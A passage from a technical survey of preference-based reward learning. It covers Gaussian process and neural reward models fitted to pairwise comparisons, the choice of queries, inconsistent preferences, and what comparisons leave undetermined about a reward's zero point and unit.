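So far the noise scale and the kernel have been given. Chu and Ghahramani choose them by maximizing the *evidence*, the probability of the observed answers averaged over every reward function the prior allows. Under the Laplace approximation it is

$$p(\text{answers}) \approx \frac{e^{-S(\hat{\mathbf{r}})}}{\sqrt{\det(I + K\Lambda)}}.$$

The numerator is large when plausible rewards fit the answers well. The denominator penalizes settings that fit the answers only when the rewards are tuned precisely. With a very short length scale, for example, the model can fit almost any set of answers, so it assigns little probability to the ones that occurred.

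The evidence depends on the ratio of the amplitude to the noise scale, and multiplying both by ten changes nothing. Chu and Ghahramani therefore fix the amplitude at 1 and estimate $\sigma$, while Benavoli and Azzimonti divide the rewards by $\sigma$ and estimate the amplitude. In both versions, a learned reward of 0.36 has nothing to do with points on anyone's rating scale. (A later section covers exactly what comparisons leave undetermined.)

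In the worked example, A and B are equally likely to win before any data, so the evidence from one comparison is exactly 1/2 at every noise scale. The Laplace formula instead gives 0.496 when $\sigma = 1$ and 0.37 when $\sigma = 0.1$. Using it to choose the noise scale would therefore favour $\sigma = 1$, although a single comparison contains no information about the noise scale. Repeating the comparison does provide information, because the chance that someone gives the same answer twice is 67% when $\sigma = 1$ and 96% when $\sigma = 0.1$.

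The search for the best settings can get stuck in a local optimum, unlike the search for $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$. Chu and Ghahramani suggest trying several starting points and keeping the result with the highest evidence.

### Cost and first tests

The slowest step is working with the $n \times n$ matrix, which takes time proportional to $n^3$. Doubling the number of different handovers makes a fit take about eight times as long, but more comparisons among the same handovers add almost no time. Chu and Ghahramani tested this on 201 medical documents, which experts had graded for relevance to a query. The time per fit barely changed between 100 and 1,000 training pairs, while the time for a support vector machine trained on the pairs grew roughly as the number of pairs to the power 2.2.

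This advantage depends on comparing the same items repeatedly. If a robot shows two new trajectories in every comparison, $n$ is twice $m$, and the computation still grows with the cube of the number of comparisons.

To test accuracy, Chu and Ghahramani took five standard datasets with a numerical target, such as house prices, and turned pairs of targets into comparisons. They trained on 100 to 1,000 pairs and tested on 20,000, repeating this 20 times. The Gaussian process got 12% to 18% of the test pairs wrong. It was significantly better than the support vector machine on three datasets and slightly better on the other two. On computer performance, for example, its error rate was 12.1%, against 15.3% for the support vector machine.

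Giving each feature its own length scale lets the model learn to ignore irrelevant features. This reduced the error on Boston house prices from 12.9% to 10.4%, but raised it from 14.4% to 16.6% on a chemical dataset with 27 features and only 100 training pairs, presumably because there were too many length scales to estimate.

These tests are easier than learning from people in one important way. Every comparison is based on a single number, so the answers can't contradict each other.

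### Pinning the reward to zero

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the differences, and hence all the predicted answers, unchanged. In Chu and Ghahramani's model, the prior mean of zero settles the matter by keeping the rewards centred near zero. Bıyık and colleagues fix the constant explicitly. They pick an arbitrary reference point $\bar{x}$ in the space of trajectory features and set its reward to zero by using the kernel

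$$k_0(x, x') = k(x, x') - k(x, \bar{x})\,k(\bar{x}, x'),$$

where $k$ is a squared-exponential kernel with amplitude 1. This is the covariance that remains after observing, without noise, a reward of zero at $\bar{x}$. The variance $k_0(\bar{x}, \bar{x})$ is therefore zero, and it rises towards 1 far from the reference.

Bıyık and colleagues argue that this adds no assumption, because subtracting a function's value at $\bar{x}$ from the whole function doesn't change the preferences. The model can still represent the same preferences, but the prior probabilities change. If B is the reference point in the worked example, the standard deviation of $r_A - r_B$ before the comparison is 1 instead of 1.41. The exact chance that A wins again is then 0.61 instead of 0.67.

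The effect weakens with distance from the reference point. Keeping the ordinary kernel and subtracting $r(\bar{x})$ from every reward after fitting would remove it completely, because the subtraction doesn't change any of the differences between rewards.

### Choosing the next comparison

A single comparison carries so little information that the choice of comparisons matters. Chu and Ghahramani suggested choosing comparisons by their expected information gain but left this to future work. Bıyık developed such a method for robot trajectories in 2020, and the 2023 journal version extends it.

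Let $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ be the uncertainty, in bits, of an answer with probability $p$. The information gain from comparing A and B is

$$h\!\left(\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2 + v}}\right)\right) - \mathbb{E}\!\left[h\!\left(\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)\right)\right].$$

The first term is the model's total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the part that would remain even if the model knew the rewards exactly, because the person's choices are noisy. The difference is what the answer can teach about the rewards. Some invented cases with a noise scale of 1 show how the terms interact:

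| Pair | Predicted difference | Variance of difference | Total uncertainty | From the person's noise | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same handover twice | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Two very similar handovers | 0 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Two unfamiliar, unlike handovers | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| A likely winner and a likely loser | 2 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.18 |

The model can't predict the answer in any of the first three cases, but only the third is worth asking about. Choosing the pair with the most uncertain answer would therefore be a poor rule. Some older methods for linear rewards, which are designed to rule out as many reward functions as possible, can even ask the person to compare a trajectory with itself. Information gain gives that comparison the lowest possible score. Choosing pairs by information gain also tends to produce questions that people find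 easy, because it penalizes pairs where the person would be unsure.

Bıyık and colleagues give a closed-form approximation for the second term, which makes the rule practical. The printed formula appears to be missing a factor of two in the noise variance. It gives a gain of 0.41 bits for the two unfamiliar handovers, but the exact value is 0.28 bits.

### Driver, Tosser and Swimmer

Bıyık and colleagues tested their method in three simulations. In Driver, another car cuts in front of the robot's car. The reward depends on four features: the distance to the other car, the speed, the heading and the distance from the lane centre. In Tosser, a robot hits a falling capsule towards baskets, and the features are the capsule's range and number of flips. Swimmer, which the 2020 paper did not include, is a three-link robot moving across a plane. Nobody designed features for it, so the model used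 ten averages of its angles, velocities and motor torques.

A program simulated the person, choosing between trajectories according to a known reward plus normal noise. Each method could use up to 200 questions. Bıyık and colleagues then measured how well the learned reward predicted noiseless answers about new trajectories. They chose a varied test set because random actions mostly produce dull trajectories, such as a car creeping back and forth, and they warn that testing on these can make random questions look as good as carefully chosen ones.

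When the true reward was a quadratic function of the features, the Gaussian process beat a linear reward model in all three tasks. The linear model's results varied widely, depending on how close each random quadratic was to linear. The Gaussian process also learned much faster when questions were chosen by information gain rather than at random.

When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster. The Gaussian process caught up in Driver and Tosser, but in Swimmer it was improving but still behind after 200 comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to Swimmer's ten features. A linear model has only ten weights to learn, whereas a Gaussian process has to learn about each region of a ten-dimensional space from comparisons made nearby. They suggest keeping both models and using the answers to choose between them, but haven't tried it.

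Often the aim is only to find the best trajectory, so learning exactly how bad the bad ones are wastes questions. Bıyık and colleagues therefore changed the rule so that one side of every comparison is the trajectory the model currently ranks highest. They measured *regret*, the true reward of the best trajectory minus that of the model's top-ranked trajectory. In Swimmer, the modified rule had the lowest regret throughout the 200 questions. In Driver, it had lower regret at first, but the original rule eventually did better, probably because it kept exploring regions that had wrongly looked unpromising. In Tosser, with two features, the rules performed about equally well.

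The modified rule is also much faster. It took about 0.12 seconds to choose a question from 1,000 stored trajectories, while the original rule took more than 80 seconds. Thompson sampling took only a few thousandths of a second but ended with higher regret in Driver and Swimmer. It compares the previous winner with the best trajectory under a reward function drawn at random from the posterior. Bıyık and colleagues suspect that it often compares two trajectories with nearly equal rewards, so the answers are mostly noise.

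### Mini-golf with real people

Bıyık and colleagues also had ten people teach a robot arm to play a form of mini-golf with eight targets. Each person first gave the targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot had no access to the scores or the target locations, and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot.

Each person answered 50 questions in shuffled order. Fifteen were selected by information gain for a Gaussian process, 15 by information gain for a linear model, and 15 at random for another Gaussian process. The remaining five, also random, were the test set. At the end, the robot played the best shot according to each model, and the person rated each shot from 1 to 9.

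| Method | Test answers predicted | Rating of final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear model, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

Both advantages of the first method are statistically significant at the 5% level, but the prediction result comes from only 50 test questions, five for each of ten people, so 74% is 37 correct answers and 62% is 31. The ratings are stronger evidence because each person rated all three shots, so a generous or severe rating scale affects every method alike.

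The linear model was also bound to fail at this task, because a linear reward always has its maximum at the edge of the permitted speeds and angles, so the robot could never aim for a target in the middle. The study shows that 15 well-chosen comparisons can be enough for a Gaussian process with two features, but not that people's rewards for driving or handing over a bottle are nonlinear enough to need one.

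### Asking only about what affects behaviour

Information gain treats every detail of the reward as equally worth learning, so a robot that will only work indoors might still ask about rain. Daniel and colleagues' expected policy divergence avoided such questions when the feedback was ratings, and two later rules do something similar for more kinds of feedback.

In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) keep a set of policies that could still be the best and choose the question that is most informative about the differences between them. A question about behaviour that all these policies share therefore has no value, even if the reward for that behaviour is very uncertain.

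*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer define which differences between reward functions matter. The designer supplies a measure of how well two reward functions agree, for example on how they rank a set of trajectories from the place where the robot will work. For each possible question, the computer estimates how well two reward functions drawn from the posterior would agree, on average, after the person answers. It then asks the question with the highest expected agreement. The robot gains nothing by distinguishing reward functions that differ only in ways the measure ignores. Ordinary information gain is a special case of this rule.

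In three experiments, Ellis and colleagues asked questions in one setting and tested the learned reward in another. The first used artificial data with 15 features. The second transferred a reward for spoon-feeding a patient from one model of robot arm to another. The third took a reward for writing quality, learned from comments on a veterinary forum, and applied it to a philosophy forum. Their rule for choosing questions beat information gain in all three, by up to 85%.

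The forum comments were real, but a program simulated the readers by giving random weights to features such as sentiment and readability. The models used a fixed set of parameters instead of a Gaussian process. In the forum experiment, the version designed to match rankings did worse at matching them than another version. Choosing the measure that matches the goal therefore isn't always best, perhaps because the algorithm looks only one question ahead.

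### When no single reward fits the answers

All these methods assume that one latent value orders all the items. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The three reward differences add up to zero,

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0,$$

so they can't all be positive. The probit model can explain one such cycle as a mistake. But if the person went round it reliably, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A 76% of the time each, the best fit would be three equal rewards. The model would then predict 50% for every pair and treat a stable pattern as pure noise.

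Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2020), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, argue that such patterns are common. A feature of C might matter when someone compares C with A but not with B. In the handover example, a person might notice speed in one pair and the force of the grip in another. Chau and colleagues also cite a study of search-engine ranking methods in which usually no single method beat every other method more than half the time.

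Their solution is to put the Gaussian process on pairs. A function $g(x, x')$ gives the strength of preference for $x$ over $x'$, with the single requirement that $g(x, x') = -g(x', x)$. If $g(x, x') = r(x) - r(x')$, the model is the same as Chu and Ghahramani's, and the covariance between two pairs is

$$k(u, v) + k(u', v') - k(u, v') - k(u', v),$$

where one pair is $(u, u')$ and the other $(v, v')$. Chau and colleagues replace this with

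$$k(u, v)\,k(u', v') - k(u, v')\,k(u', v),$$

which allows cycles. With a suitable kernel $k$, it can approximate any bounded, continuous preference function of this kind as closely as one likes.

Chau and colleagues' kernel is more flexible but needs more data. Take three unrelated items with the same prior and noise as in the worked example, and suppose A beats B and B beats C. Under Chu and Ghahramani's model, the exact chance that A beats C is 69%. Under Chau and colleagues' kernel it is still 50%, because their model generalizes from one pair to another only when each item in the first pair resembles its counterpart in the second. Their model also doesn't assign a reward to a single trajectory, which is a serious drawback when the goal is to train a policy to maximize reward.

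Sometimes the items fall into groups, and people can rank them within each group but not across groups. For example, an online shop's customers may rank kettles and rank novels but have no real preference between a kettle and a novel. Chau and colleagues show that the table of preference strengths then has only two underlying components per group. They estimate the table and use its components to sort the items into groups. Each group then has its own reward function.

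Chau and colleagues report that their model predicted better than Chu and Ghahramani's on every real dataset they tried, and they take this as evidence that inconsistent preferences are widespread. The result is suggestive, but a more flexible model can also predict better because it compensates for missing features or a badly chosen kernel, even if people's preferences contain no cycles.

Benavoli and Azzimonti object to using such a model by default. They think it is more accurate and informative to model why someone appears inconsistent. The person may be making random errors, may be unable to tell two options apart when their rewards differ by less than some threshold, or may care about several things at once.

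In the last case, each item has several latent rewards, and the person clearly prefers one item only if it is better on all of them. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023) repeats a simulation by Chau and colleagues in which each item has a hidden type, and the types of the two items determine which reward function decides between them. It then adds a version in which an item must win on every reward function. This version leaves some pairs without a winner, but it can't produce cycles, because if A beats B on every reward function and B beats C on every one, then A also beats C on every one.

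The two explanations therefore call for different data. If people are torn between several aims, they need to be able to answer "neither", which the probit model for forced choices doesn't allow. If their preferences really are cyclic, the same cycle should reappear when they judge the same pairs again. A single round of comparisons can't distinguish a real cycle from a few mistakes.

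## Fitting neural networks and decision trees to comparisons

The Gaussian processes described so far work on a short list of features for each trajectory, and the computation they need grows with the cube of the number of trajectories. A neural network can take raw input such as video frames, and its training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Engineers usually want the network to score single steps, so that a robot can learn which part of a run was good, but people compare whole runs or clips.

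### From clips to single steps

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained such a network from comparisons of clips lasting one or two seconds. The network predicts a reward $\hat r_t$ for each step, and the predicted return of a clip is the sum, $G = \sum_t \hat r_t$. The difference between two returns goes into the Bradley-Terry formula with a noise scale of 1. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's answer:

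$$L = \ln\!\left(1 + e^{-(G_{\text{winner}} - G_{\text{loser}})}\right).$$

Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the total loss. If the person calls two clips equally good, the comparison counts as half a win for each. If the person can't compare them, Christiano and colleagues drop the pair.

Suppose two handover clips have three steps each, with these invented predictions:

| Step | Clip A | Clip B |
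|---|---|---|
| Approach | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Grip | 0.1 (steady) | −0.3 (jerk) |
| Release | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Return | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The model gives A a 60% chance of winning. If the person does prefer A, the loss is 0.51, and its slope with respect to each step's reward has size 0.4. Training pushes the rewards for A's steps up and those for B's steps down equally hard. These pushes cancel for the approach and the release, which are in both clips, so the reward rises for the steady grip and falls for the jerk. Steps in real clips rarely match this exactly, so the network needs many comparisons to learn which features consistently appear in the preferred clips.

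Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability of either answer never falls below 5%. When a careless answer contradicts a predicted reward gap of 10, this assumption reduces the loss from 10 to 3.

On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed, and in one game the agent never got past the first level. In the best-known result, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour, even though nobody had written a reward function for a backflip.

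Christiano and colleagues also trained the network by regression on the true total reward of each clip. These rewards had no errors and were all on one scale, yet on the robot tasks regression did much worse than learning from comparisons. They attribute this to large variation in the size of the rewards, which makes regression hard. In the Atari games, where they reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better. So comparisons can be easier to learn from even when no annotator's scale is involved.

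### One score per response

Most language-model developers use the same loss but give each response a single score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method. An engineer adds a small linear layer to a trained language model. This layer turns the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into one number, $r(x, y)$, for prompt $x$ and response $y$. This number replaces the summed return in the loss.

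Annotators often rank several responses to a prompt at once. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, they ranked 4 to 9 responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Shuffling these pairs into the dataset as if they were unrelated made the reward model overfit, so OpenAI kept all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged their losses.

The loss involves only the last token, so training doesn't give the scores at earlier tokens any meaning. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026), the largest standard model picked the preferred response 93.5% of the time from its final scores, but only 60.1% of the time from its scores halfway through, where some smaller models were at chance. Nikulkov then added two penalties, one for the gap between each token's score and the final score, and one for the gap between neighbouring tokens' scores. The largest model's halfway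 accuracy rose to 88.9%, and its final accuracy barely changed, at 93.6%. Halfway accuracy improved much less for some small models, one of which reached only 57.6%. In one example, a response lists Fibonacci numbers, and the new model's score drops sharply at the token where the response gives 10 instead of 8.

### Replacing the prior and the uncertainty

In a Gaussian process, the kernel keeps the rewards from growing without bound and determines how uncertain the model is. A neural network has no kernel, so engineers need one method to limit the rewards and another to estimate uncertainty.

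The usual substitute for the prior is *regularisation*, a penalty on large weights. Christiano and colleagues held back part of the data and adjusted the penalty until the loss on that part was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. For language models, it is standard to train on each comparison only once. The language model's earlier training presumably provides much of what the kernel did, such as treating similar responses alike.

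To estimate uncertainty, Christiano and colleagues trained an *ensemble* of three networks, each on a different random sample of the comparisons. They asked people about the pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most. Like information gain, this avoids pairs for which every network predicts a probability near one half. But three networks approximate a posterior only crudely, and choosing pairs at random worked better on some tasks.

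Networks also tend to need more data. The Gaussian process for mini-golf had two inputs and learned from 15 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues used hundreds or thousands, and Nikulkov's dataset has about 80,000. The tasks are also far harder, so these figures don't show how much of the increase is due to the network. Bewley and colleagues trained networks on simulated aircraft with 1,000 comparisons and saw no major drop in performance when they used a quarter as many.

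### Choosing a zero and a spread

Comparisons do not determine the learned reward's zero point or unit, as the next section explains. A network's outputs can therefore be centred on any value, which causes problems when an engineer combines several networks or trains a policy on their outputs.

Christiano and colleagues rescaled each network in the ensemble separately before averaging, because otherwise the network with the widest range of outputs would have dominated the average. They also gave the rewards a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation before training the policy. After this step, a difference in reward is relative to the spread of rewards over whatever behaviour the engineer normalised over, so a difference of 1 no longer corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scoring option is chosen, as it does in the fitted Bradley-Terry model.

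Language models have a further problem, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt and each prompt can therefore have its own zero. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out what this does to a cautious ensemble that takes the lowest of several models' scores. The model that happens to have the lowest zero for a prompt decides every score for that prompt. The proposed remedy is to add a penalty to the loss,

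$$\eta\,\big(r(x, y_{\text{winner}}) + r(x, y_{\text{loser}})\big)^2,$$

with a small positive $\eta$. If the scores are 5 and 3, the penalty moves them to 1 and −1. The gap is still 2, so the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change. With three responses the penalty is no longer free. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, with gaps of 2. Scores of 2, 0 and −2 give pair sums of 2 and −2, and no choice of zero makes both sums vanish, so the penalty also squeezes the gaps a little. This is a good reason to keep $\eta$ small. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for a widely used training library, includes the penalty as an option with an example coefficient of 0.01, but leaves it off by default.

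Centring makes scores from different models easier to combine, but the zero point is only a convention. If both responses to one prompt are excellent and both responses to another are terrible, the penalty still pulls each pair's average score towards zero.

### Reward trees

A neural network's reward function is hard to inspect, so Bewley and colleagues fit a decision tree instead. The tree sorts steps into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether an aircraft is below a certain altitude. All steps in the same final group, or *leaf*, get the same reward.

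They begin by ignoring the features and using the Bradley-Terry loss to estimate one return $g_i$ for each trajectory. They rescale these estimates so that their standard deviation equals the average number of steps and either the lowest or the highest is zero. The reward of leaf $l$ is then

$$r_l = \sum_i \frac{g_i}{T_i}\,\frac{n_{il}}{\sum_j n_{jl}},$$

where $T_i$ is the length of trajectory $i$ and $n_{il}$ is the number of its steps in the leaf. Each trajectory spreads its return evenly over its steps, and the leaf takes the average over all the steps that fall in it.

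For example, two ten-step handovers might have estimated returns of 20 and 0. The better one has eight gentle steps and two rough ones, and the worse one has the reverse. Averaging gives the gentle leaf a reward of 1.6 per step and the rough leaf 0.4. Adding up these rewards gives returns of 13.6 and 6.4, so the order is right but the gap has shrunk from 20 to 7.2. Bewley and colleagues found this simple averaging more robust than several cleverer schemes. To grow the tree, they add whichever question most reduces the number of comparisons the tree gets wrong, and afterwards they prune questions that don't help. This criterion depends only on the direction of each comparison, so it doesn't restore the size of the gaps.

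They tested the trees on three simulated flying tasks: joining another jet in formation (Follow), keeping it in sight as it turns (Chase), and approaching a runway (Land). Each run used 1,000 comparisons among 200 trajectories. The results below are medians of ten runs. They show how much worse an agent did with the learned reward than with the true one, as a fraction of how much worse a random policy did, so lower is better.

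| Task | Network | Tree grown on wrong comparisons | Tree grown on variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The trees did slightly worse than the networks, but they have about 20 leaves, so a person can read them. For example, the best Chase tree captured the altitude of 50 below which the true reward turns sharply negative, but not the ideal distance of 20 to the other jet, since none of its splits used a distance below 43.3. This would be hard to spot in a network. However, a program made all the comparisons, so the trees remain untested on human ones. Errors in up to about 20% of the program's comparisons did little harm.

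### A distribution over nine ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a reward model that outputs a probability for each rating from 1 to 9 instead of one number (*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026)). It needs no extra layer, because it takes the probabilities that the language model gives to the digits 1 to 9 as its next token. The chance that response A beats response B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn independently for B:

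$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_A(s) \sum_{t<s} p_B(t).$$

If A's rating is equally likely to be 6 or 8, and B's is equally likely to be 5 or 7, then A wins with probability 0.75. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability. The final score is the average rating, which is 7 for A and 6 for B.

With continuous ratings, Bradley-Terry is the special case in which every response's rating follows a Gumbel distribution with the same spread. A distribution over nine whole-number ratings can only approximate that case, but it can also take shapes that Bradley-Terry can't express, such as two peaks when annotators disagree.

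After training on 130,000 examples, the version with 32 billion parameters averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks, against 71.3% for GPT-4o, the best earlier model in the comparison. Most of the earlier models date from 2024, so a fairer comparison is with the same language model trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. That model scored 1.1 to 2.1 points lower on each benchmark, so the improvement is real but modest.

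In an extended version of the method, some responses also have a label of bad, normal or good, and training steers their ratings towards 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9 respectively. The labels hardly affected which response won, changing the four-benchmark average by less than one point in either direction. But on 200 responses that experts had picked as clearly good or clearly bad, they moved the good ones up to 7–9 and the bad ones down to 1–3. Even without the labels, good responses generally scored above 5 and bad ones below. Comparisons can't supply such a midpoint, so it presumably comes from the rating criteria in the prompt and what the language model had already learned about scores out of nine.

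The spread of the nine probabilities is also supposed to show how confident the model is. But this loss does not force the spread to widen for an unfamiliar kind of response, whereas a Gaussian process's uncertainty necessarily rises far from the data.

### Return or regret?

All these models assume that people prefer the clip with the higher return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people look instead at *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected return obtainable from state $s$ onwards. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip with return $G$ is

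$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(G + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big).$$

The two response models are then

$$P_{\text{return}}(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_A - G_B)}}, \qquad P_{\text{regret}}(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}_B - \text{regret}_A)}}.$$

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a car near a brick wall. The numbers here are invented:

| Clip | Best value at start | Return | Best value at end | Regret |
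|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds towards the wall, no crash yet | 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Escapes a looming crash with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The return model gives a 73% probability that people will prefer the car heading for the wall, because the crash falls outside the clip. The regret model predicts with near certainty that they will prefer the escape. When outcomes depend on chance, Knox and colleagues judge each action by its expected result, so a foolish bet has the same regret whether it wins or loses.

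They first tested the models on 100 small random grid worlds, using a program that answered according to each model in turn. Learning from regret produced near-optimal policies more often at every dataset size, with or without noise in the answers. This shows that people's answers would be more informative if they compared regret, but not that people actually do so.

Online participants learned a delivery game with known rewards, expressed in dollars, and compared short clips. Excluding people who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 answers from 50 people. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the actual answers was 54% for the return model and 57% for the regret model, compared with 50% for guessing. Among pairs with the same difference in return, people also tended to prefer the clip that ended in a better position relative to its start. Both models always led to a near-optimal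 policy with 181 or more comparisons, but the regret model did so more often with 18 to 90.

The advantage in prediction is small and comes from one simple game. However, Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons to help the return model, which learned policies worse than random without them. Christiano and colleagues had also seen people reward progress. In a driving game that counts only the cars passed, their annotators favoured clips in which the car was catching up with others. The agent trained on their preferences did better than a standard one trained on the game's score.

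Regret is hard to use mainly because $V^*$ depends on the reward the model is still learning. Computing $V^*$ exactly would require solving the whole task again after every update. Knox and colleagues approximate it with a fixed set of policies, computing in advance how much of each feature each policy accumulates. They can then quickly compute the value of each of these policies for any new reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

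The choice between the two models matters most for short clips that start in different states. If two runs start in the same state, have predictable steps and continue to the end of the task, their regrets differ by as much as their returns, and the two models agree. Two complete responses to one prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends there. If it continues, an annotator may prefer a clarifying question to a hasty answer because the question should lead to a better answer later. A model that treats this preference as a judgement of the response alone will give the question itself a high reward.

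## What comparisons reveal about the zero and unit of a reward

Whether people compare returns or regrets, the probability of their answer depends only on the difference between two values, divided by the noise scale. Some features of the reward therefore have no effect on the answers, so collecting more answers can't reveal them. A feature is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it, provided the response model is right. Comparisons alone usually leave both the zero and the unit of a reward unidentifiable. They can identify the relative sizes of the gaps between its values, even though each answer gives only an order.

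### What drops out of a choice

Adding a constant $c$ to the latent reward of both handovers changes nothing, because

$$(r_A + c) - (r_B + c) = r_A - r_B.$$

An annotator's rating scale also has no effect on comparisons if the annotator makes no errors. Someone who compares latent rewards directly never uses the scale. Someone who first converts both rewards into ratings picks A when $g_j(r_A) > g_j(r_B)$, which happens exactly when $r_A > r_B$ because $g_j$ is increasing. Ana, Ben and Cara would therefore give the same answers to all ten possible comparisons of their five handovers.

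The effect of errors depends on where they arise. If Cara misperceives the handovers but converts her impressions into numbers accurately, her scale still has no effect on her choices, because the higher impression always gets the higher number. If the errors affect the numbers themselves, her choices depend on $g_j(r_A) - g_j(r_B)$, and a model fitted to them learns $g_j(r)$ instead of $r$. This changes only the zero and the unit for a straight-line scale like Ben's, but Cara's scale gives the learned reward the same bend as her ratings, even though she never reported a rating. Her choices would not show that the bend comes from her scale, because someone whose latent reward really had that bend would choose in the same way.

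The unit drops out together with the noise scale. For any positive $c$,

$$\frac{c\,r_A - c\,r_B}{c\,\beta} = \frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta},$$

so multiplying every reward and the noise scale by the same constant leaves every choice probability unchanged. Suppose a person prefers A to B 73% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, $(r_A - r_B)/\beta$ is then 1. If the inverse temperature $1/\beta$ is 1, the rewards differ by 1, and if it is 2, they differ by 0.5. Suppose the same person prefers B to C 88% of the time. That gap is 2 in the first case and 1 in the second, so it is twice the gap between A and B either way.

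The usual loss for language models sets $\beta = 1$, so one unit of reward is the gap at which people choose the better response 73% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that estimating the noise scale requires a calibration reward, meaning the engineer must already know the rewards of some options. For example, if A's reward is known to be 10 points higher than B's and people choose A 73% of the time, $\beta = 10$.

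### The same trade-off in a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process has a prior on the size of the rewards, so it might seem to settle the unit. It only moves the question to the amplitude $\alpha$. Multiply every reward, the amplitude and the noise scale $\sigma$ by $c$. The kernel is proportional to $\alpha^2$, so $K$ becomes $c^2K$, and the penalty from the prior stays the same:

$$(c\,\mathbf{r})^\top (c^2 K)^{-1} (c\,\mathbf{r}) = \mathbf{r}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{r}.$$

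The probabilities of the answers don't change either, so both models fit equally well and make the same predictions. In the earlier example with one comparison, an amplitude of 1 and a noise scale of 1 gave rewards of ±0.36 and a 65% chance that A wins again. With both set to 10, the rewards are ±3.6 and the chance is still 65%. Changing only the amplitude or only the noise scale does change the predictions, so the answers can determine the ratio of the two.

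Chu and Ghahramani, and Bıyık and colleagues, fix the amplitude at 1, so the unit of reward is its standard deviation under the prior. Benavoli and Azzimonti instead fix the noise scale, which is also fixed in most neural reward models, so the unit is the size of the person's errors.

### A constant for every step or every prompt

When a reward model scores single steps, adding $c$ to the reward of every step raises the undiscounted return of a $T$-step trajectory by $cT$. The difference between two returns therefore changes by

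$$c\,(T_A - T_B).$$

Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the difference in return between two trajectories of the same length. If the lengths differ, it can reverse the predicted preference. Suppose a quick handover takes three steps and has a return of 2, while a slow one takes five steps and has a return of 1. Adding 1 to every step changes the returns to 5 and 6, so the slow handover now has the higher return.

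Comparisons between clips of equal length thus give no information about $c$. This is harmless if all runs have the same length. But if the robot can end a run early, a $c$ that is too high rewards it for dawdling, and one that is too low rewards it for finishing as soon as possible. Normalising the rewards to a mean of zero picks a value of $c$, but that value may be wrong.

For language models, an offset can depend on the prompt. If people only compare responses to the same prompt $x$, then any function $f(x)$ cancels:

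$$\big(r(x, y_1) + f(x)\big) - \big(r(x, y_2) + f(x)\big) = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2).$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states a basic property of the Bradley-Terry loss: adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. If two answers to a medical question score 5 and 3, and two poems written in response to another prompt score −1 and −2, the comparisons don't show that the worse medical answer is better than the better poem, because adding 10 to both poems' scores would fit the data equally well.

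More generally, each group of items has its own free offset if no chain of comparisons connects it to the rest. In Bradley's taste test, comparisons connected all four versions of the food, so a single convention fixed the zero for all of them. Comparing responses to different prompts would likewise connect their zeros. Without such comparisons, the relation between their scores depends on how the network generalises. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) also shows that the number of comparisons needed to estimate the scores accurately depends on how well the comparisons connect the items.

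### What unlimited comparisons leave undetermined

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives the most precise account of these ambiguities for step rewards. It assumes a finite number of states and actions, discounted returns, unlimited data and a correct response model. It models noisy comparisons using Bradley-Terry with a known noise scale.

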